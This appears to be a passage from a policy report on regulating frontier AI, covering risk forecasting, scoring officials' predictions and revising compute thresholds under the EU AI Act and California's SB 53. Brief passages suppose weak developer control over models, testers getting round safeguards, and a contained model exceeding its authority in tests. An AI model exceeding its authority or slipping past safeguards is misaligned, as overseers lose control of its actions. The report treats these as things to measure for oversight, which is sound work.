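The regulator can still use near misses to update her estimate. Suppose she thinks the year's breaches had a 90% chance if developers' control over their models is dangerously weak, and a 45% chance if it is adequate. The breaches then double the odds that control is dangerously weak, which would raise a prior of 2% to about 4%. She shouldn't double the odds again for each breach, because all of them involved one company's models and may share a cause.

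### Smaller harms, short-run questions and other technologies

A regulator could also count small accidents and extrapolate to large ones. Suppose AI causes 100 accidents a year with at least one death, and that accidents become rarer by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in deaths. If the factor is about 6.3, there will be 2.5 accidents a year with at least 100 deaths, and one every century with at least 100,000. If the factor is about 16, there will be 0.4 a year with at least 100 deaths, and one every 10,000 years with at least 100,000. The two estimates differ about sixfold at 100 deaths, where she can observe accidents, but a hundredfold at 100,000, the level she cares about.

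The extrapolation also assumes that large and small accidents have similar causes. This may be reasonable for software faults, where the same bug can affect ten customers or ten million. It is much less reasonable for engineered epidemics, because we can learn almost nothing about them from the number of people harmed by a chatbot's bad medical advice.

A regulator can identify badly calibrated forecasters by asking them hundreds of short-run questions and checking their answers within a year. But forecasters who score well on these questions may not be well calibrated about rare disasters. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to views on long-run risk, and in the wet-lab trial the specialists in the subject made the worst forecasts. A forecaster's errors can also be correlated. If one unexpected breakthrough decides 50 questions about AI progress, those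 questions are closer to one test than to 50.

Comparisons with other technologies depend on which technologies the regulator includes. Suppose she lists ten that people once feared and that caused no catastrophe. The next then has an 8% chance of causing one under the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule. If she lists 100, the chance falls to about 1%. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this kind of inference can go wrong because the sample is too small or because the new product belongs to a different population. They know of no convincing measure of how similar two software products are. A developer's good methods can't make up for the lack of such a measure, since the US National Academies warn that even an organisation with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software.

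### Scoring the parts of a decision

A regulator can still build up a useful forecasting record if she breaks each decision into parts whose outcomes she will see. Before approving a model, she could write down the probability that

- outside testers will get round its safeguards within 90 days
- a second laboratory will reproduce its main danger-test score to within 5 points
- its developer will detect a staged breach within an hour
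- its developer will report a serious incident in the first year.

With eight such questions for each of ten approvals a year, she would have 80 scored forecasts a year.

She also learns more quickly from these forecasts because the outcomes are less rare. If the true rate is 20%, she needs about 33 independent questions, on average, before the evidence favors a forecast of 20% over one of 40% by odds of 20 to 1.

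An official's forecast can be scored by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose one official gives a 70% chance that testers will get round the safeguards, another gives 30%, and the testers succeed. The first official's score is 0.3², or 0.09, and the second's is 0.7², or 0.49. An official who averages more than 0.25 over many questions is doing worse than someone who always answers 50%, which scores 0.25 every time. An outside body should choose the questions, because officials may choose easy ones.

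She can also score some forecasts about blocked models if their developers keep testing them under containment. OpenAI's staff could predict how often GPT-6.1 Astra would exceed its authority in a new set of tests, then compare the prediction with the results. This would check their understanding of the model's behaviour, but not their estimate of the harm it would have done.

A regulator can score well on her forecasts of the individual steps toward a catastrophe and still misjudge the overall risk. Suppose that risk is the product of the probabilities of four steps, and her estimates are accurate for three of them but ten times too low for the last, from a breach to mass deaths. Her overall estimate is then also ten times too low, and her scores will never show the error if no breach ever causes mass deaths.

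For a step like this, she can at least check the reasoning. She could give the same evidence to two teams that don't confer. If one estimates 0.1% and the other 5%, she learns without a disaster that at least one is badly wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both teams may have learned the same mistaken assumptions. She could also ask each team to write down beforehand how much a particular test result would change its estimate, then check whether it does. And she could plant a few false figures in the evidence, as the cyberattack modelling study did, to see whether reviewers notice.

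Her officials' performance reviews should rely more on these checks than on whether a disaster happened, because even a reckless official can easily make ten approvals without one.

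## Revising a threshold after it is set

A compute threshold goes out of date even if the regulator chose it well, because the largest training runs keep growing and better methods get more capability from the same amount of compute. Lawmakers can plan for this in several ways, such as scheduling a review or using a formula that adjusts the threshold automatically. Each involves some delay, uncertainty for companies, or opportunity for lobbying.

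### How quickly a fixed threshold drifts

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, the time t it takes to grow tenfold is given by

5^t = 10, so t ≈ 1.43 years,

or about 17 months. A threshold that starts at the size of the largest run is a tenth of that size 17 months later, and a hundredth in less than three years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses a growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, which makes it 18 months.

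Whether a regulator should raise or lower a threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. If the compute used to train the largest models grows fivefold a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP meant to pick out those models should rise to 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP after three years. If better methods continue to halve the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability each year, a threshold meant to catch that ability should fall to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP over the same period. The two results differ by a factor of 1,000, so a regulator who never settled on a purpose could defend a large change in either direction.

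The EU's AI Act leaves some room for confusion about whether its threshold tracks an ability or the frontier. Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold that tracks an ability, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise one that tracks the frontier, because it makes large runs cheaper. The European Commission's stated aim of capturing the most advanced models favours tracking the frontier.

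### How many models exceed 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, plus 22 models that are probably below the threshold. The list stops in mid-2025. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch estimated some of the figures from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

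The table shows median forecasts for later years from Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They forecast the total computing power available for AI, estimated how much of it would go into training released models, and divided that amount among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

| Year | Models above 10^25 by year's end | Models above 10^26 by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
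|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The 90% range for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026 is 51 to 119. The median is more likely to be too low than too high, because the data leave out less notable models. But some of these models will never go on sale in the EU, so the number covered by the AI Act could be smaller. *Article 52* of the Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, and that list should provide an official count.

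Epoch projects about 30 models over the 10^26 threshold by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. This is close to Kumar and Manning's projection of 24, but both projections use Epoch's data, so their agreement is weak support for either.

The number of models that cross the threshold matters because regulators have to review what developers submit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the EU unit evaluating models had 36 staff. If a thorough assessment takes one person a year, the unit could complete at most 36 a year. On Kumar and Manning's medians, 32 models cross the threshold in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028, so the unit would start falling behind in 2027 even if all its staff worked only on assessments.

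### Reviews, delegated powers and expiry dates

A scheduled review means someone must reconsider the threshold by a fixed date. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions, including the 10^26 threshold, but only the legislature can make the change. Reviews are inexpensive and public, but they can be slow. If a recommendation takes a year to prepare and another year to become law, the largest runs will have grown 25-fold by then.

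Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend regular reviews of the EU's threshold, with experts monitoring developments between reviews. Their study, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, was written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They say their advice would probably have been different if they had written it a year earlier.

Lawmakers can avoid the slow second step by delegating the power to change the threshold. Under the AI Act, the Commission can amend it through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months. Either can extend this period to six months. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow by about half in three months, so a delay of that length is tolerable.

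However, a delegated power may go unused. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes the Commission's task as a statutory duty, but "when necessary" sets no deadline, so it is hard to show that the Commission has neglected that duty. Fewer people also watch decisions made under delegated powers.

An expiry date forces a decision, because the threshold lapses unless lawmakers renew it. This suits a rule whose supporters can't yet show that it works. But a deadlocked legislature would end the rule regardless of the evidence, and a developer with a risky model may wait for the rule to expire. If the harm is irreversible, it would be safer to let the number expire but keep the rule. For example, the law could provide that if nobody renews 10^26 within two years, the threshold becomes a tenth of the largest known training run.

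### Presumptions and exemptions

The regulator can also keep the threshold and correct misclassifications one model at a time. The AI Act does this by letting developers rebut the presumption that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk. However, Pinsent Masons points out that the developer must argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no such risk, which suggests that the Commission will rarely agree.

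Presumptions make a low threshold less burdensome for safe models, but the developer must pay for the evidence to rebut them. A large company can afford a team to prepare the case, while a small one may find it cheaper to accept the duties. If the Commission has designated a model individually, the developer must also wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must then give new reasons.

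*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions a quicker alternative, in which regulators with technical knowledge can grant exemptions. A regulator could then exempt an obviously harmless model without waiting for proof from its developer. But developers will have reason to lobby for every exemption, and competitors will suspect favouritism unless the regulator publishes her reasons.

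Both devices correct only false alarms, so the regulator still needs a way to deal with misses, such as the Commission's power to designate models.

### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A relative threshold needs no amendment because it rises as the best models improve. Brundage and colleagues, who want independent audits of leading AI companies, define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. Suppose the best model scored 60 a year ago and the best now scores 80. Any model that scores at least 60 now counts as frontier AI, and in a year the threshold will be 80.

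Brundage and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this definition. If progress slows and the best score rises only from 80 to 81, very few models will qualify. A specialised model could have a dangerous ability in one field and still score too low on general tests. Companies can also predict more easily whether they will cross a compute or revenue threshold, which helps explain why laws use those instead. Brundage and colleagues don't think the exact choice matters much to their auditing proposal, but they want any threshold written into law to be changeable.

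Lawmakers can also define the frontier by compute, for example as all models within a factor of ten of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning project that about 15 new models a year will fall in this range, and that this number will stay steady while the count above any fixed threshold climbs. A regulator could announce the current cutoff every three months, so that a company starting a run would know whether it was covered.

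One study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes comparing models by performance. It condenses scores on many benchmarks into a few measures of general capability, then uses these to find models that match the most advanced ones. This would identify a model that reached the frontier with unusually little compute, though its developer couldn't know before training whether the model would match them.

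All relative thresholds can exempt dangerous models, because a model doesn't become safer when a better one appears. Suppose the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that, so a new model trained with 10^26 FLOP is covered. A year later the largest run is 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 2.5 × 10^26, and another company can train an equally dangerous model with 10^26 FLOP without any regulatory duties. A single company could exempt its rivals by training one enormous model. Relative thresholds are therefore best for duties aimed at unknown dangers, which are most likely to appear first in the newest models. For a known danger, such as help with biological weapons, a fixed capability threshold is better.

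### The dispute over the EU's 10^25 threshold

The Commission has had the power to change its threshold since the AI Act became law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states on its plans on 18 September. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets developers contest the presumption, so the experts presumably wanted an easier route.

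Epoch's list shows roughly which models a higher threshold would have excluded. It includes two models from the French company Mistral, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Raising the threshold to 3 × 10^25 would have excluded both, along with almost half of the other models for which Epoch gives a figure. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered only two of the 25 models with figures, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and Epoch calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

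The right increase also depends on when it takes effect. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Under Kumar and Manning's median projections, a threshold of 10^26 would cover 24 models by the end of 2026, close to that target, but 47 a year later. By then a threshold of 10^27 would cover 10. A single tenfold increase would therefore delay the problem by little more than a year, and the Commission would do better to adopt a schedule of increases or a relative threshold than to debate one new number.

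In February 2026, an internal Commission document set out priorities for implementing the Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among them. The items the Commission moved down the list include the criteria for designating individual models, as Bertuzzi (2026) also reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. Raising the threshold would leave more models that only a designation can reach, so the Commission ought to settle the designation criteria first, or at least at the same time.

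By April 2026, the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although Bertuzzi reported that experts and governments had urged it to. The July amendments to the Act left the threshold at 10^25 and did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Enforcement therefore began with the 2023 threshold still in place.

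The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists seven milestones, none of which changes the threshold. Such a timeline might omit a delegated act, so this is only weak evidence that nothing has changed since July.

### Staged triggers

Part of the dispute arises because a single threshold triggers several duties, some far more burdensome than others. A regulator can instead set a low threshold for reporting, a higher one for testing, and the highest for restricting a model. The reports then provide evidence about where to set the other two thresholds.

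Suppose developers must report every model above 10^25 FLOP and test every model above 10^26 for dangerous abilities. If a test finds a dangerous ability, the developer needs permission to release the model. In one year developers report 40 models and test ten of them, and two need permission. The regulator learns from the reports how many models there are, how large they are and how they score on ordinary benchmarks. She needs this information before she moves the testing threshold.

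She still knows little about the 30 untested models, but she can now sample from them because the reports list them. If three of the 30 are dangerous, testing five at random has a 43% chance of finding at least one, and testing ten has a 72% chance. If she finds one, she has a good reason to lower the testing threshold.

The first filter in Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* leads to a similar sequence, because the closer scrutiny that follows helps decide which safeguards are appropriate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes requirements that tighten in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each one, and perhaps eventually need approval, as some rocket launches do. Regulators would gain experience before taking on the harder task. But if the requirements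 tighten on a timetable rather than in response to what earlier stages reveal, regulators aren't using the reports as they should.

The EU already has roughly three stages, with documentation duties from about 10^23 FLOP, testing duties from 10^25, and the Commission's new power to restrict individual models. One compromise would keep notification at 10^25 and move the testing duties to a higher threshold. Mistral would get most of the relief France wants, and the Commission would still know which models exist. However, separating duties that the Act imposes together may require new legislation.

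A developer that plans to release open weights would have to complete every stage before publishing them.

### Reversals without new evidence

Recent threshold reversals were not caused by new knowledge about risk, which is the kind of change review procedures are designed for. President Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's executive order and rescinded it on his first day in office, in January 2025. In Epoch's data, the first model above the order's 10^26 threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released the following month. Because no known model had crossed the threshold before the order ended, nobody found out whether 10^26 was a useful level.

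Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to the abilities of its models, included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a rewritten policy had dropped the pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

One argument for this change is that a pause by one company prevents less harm if its rivals carry on. But that argument concerns competition and doesn't show that inadequate safeguards have become less dangerous. The company could also have foreseen this problem when it made the pledge. If rivals' progress was a reason to drop the pledge, the original policy should have included that condition, so that outsiders could judge how far they could rely on it.

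The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. This is a practical reason for delay, unrelated to how risky the systems are.

These commitments differed in who could undo them. A president can rescind an order in a day, and a company can rewrite its own policy without outside approval. The California legislature has to pass a bill in public to change the state's threshold, and it will have the Department of Technology's recommendations to respond to. This process makes it harder to abandon the threshold without good reason, but it also makes mistakes in the threshold harder to correct.

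### Predictability and capture

Companies plan training runs many months ahead, so a threshold that could change at any time might apply to a run that was exempt when it began. The regulator can prevent this by giving notice, but the threshold then rests on older figures. If she revises it once a year with six months' notice, her figures are 18 months old by the time the next revision takes effect, and the largest runs have grown about elevenfold. With quarterly revisions and three months' notice, the largest runs would have grown only 2.2-fold, but companies would have to check the threshold four times a year.

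The notice period can differ for raising and lowering a threshold. A company loses little if a threshold rises without warning, since it can stop complying with the old one whenever it likes. Suddenly lowering a threshold can disrupt a training run that has already cost $100 million. But if tests show that models below the threshold can help make a biological weapon, waiting six months to lower it could be much worse than the disruption. A sensible rule would require notice of routine changes but let regulators lower the threshold immediately in response to a short list of findings, with a prompt review afterwards.

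The more easily officials can change a threshold, the more reason others have to try to influence them. France and Germany are entitled to defend their companies, but the burden on those companies is evidence about the cost of the rule, not the danger of the models. A large developer that already complies, however, may want a low threshold because it burdens smaller rivals, and an agency may resist an increase that would shrink its role.

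One safeguard is to separate the people who assess the evidence from those who change the threshold, and to publish both the assessment and any reasons for departing from it. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when moving to or from industry. The same rules would make sense for anyone who advises on a threshold.

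### What to write down in advance

When a regulator sets a threshold, she should record the forecast she relied on, the evidence that would change her mind, and which way each piece of evidence would move the threshold. For a testing threshold of 10^26 FLOP, an illustrative record might read:

- We expect the largest training runs to grow fivefold a year, and between 12 and 38 models to exceed the threshold by the end of 2026.
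- We will raise the threshold to 3 × 10^26 if more than 38 models exceed it by then and tests of 60 models between the two levels find no dangerous ability.
- We will lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 if a model between that level and 10^26 shows a dangerous ability and a second laboratory reproduces the result.

If the count falls outside the range Kumar and Manning forecast, one of the assumptions behind the threshold is probably wrong and the regulator should bring the review forward. The number of models tested also matters. If 60 independently chosen models all pass, the 95% upper bound on the share that are dangerous is about 5%, compared with 14% if only 20 are tested and all pass. The regulator could reasonably stop requiring reports after 20 passes, but should want 60 before it stops requiring tests.

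Nobody can foresee every reason to change a threshold, so the regulator should be able to depart from her recorded criteria if she explains why in public. Lobbyists would then have to argue against criteria she chose before she knew which companies would benefit.

The conditions for raising and lowering the threshold might be met at the same time, if dozens of harmless models exceed it while a dangerous one falls below it. Compute would then no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones, and the regulator would need to measure something else.
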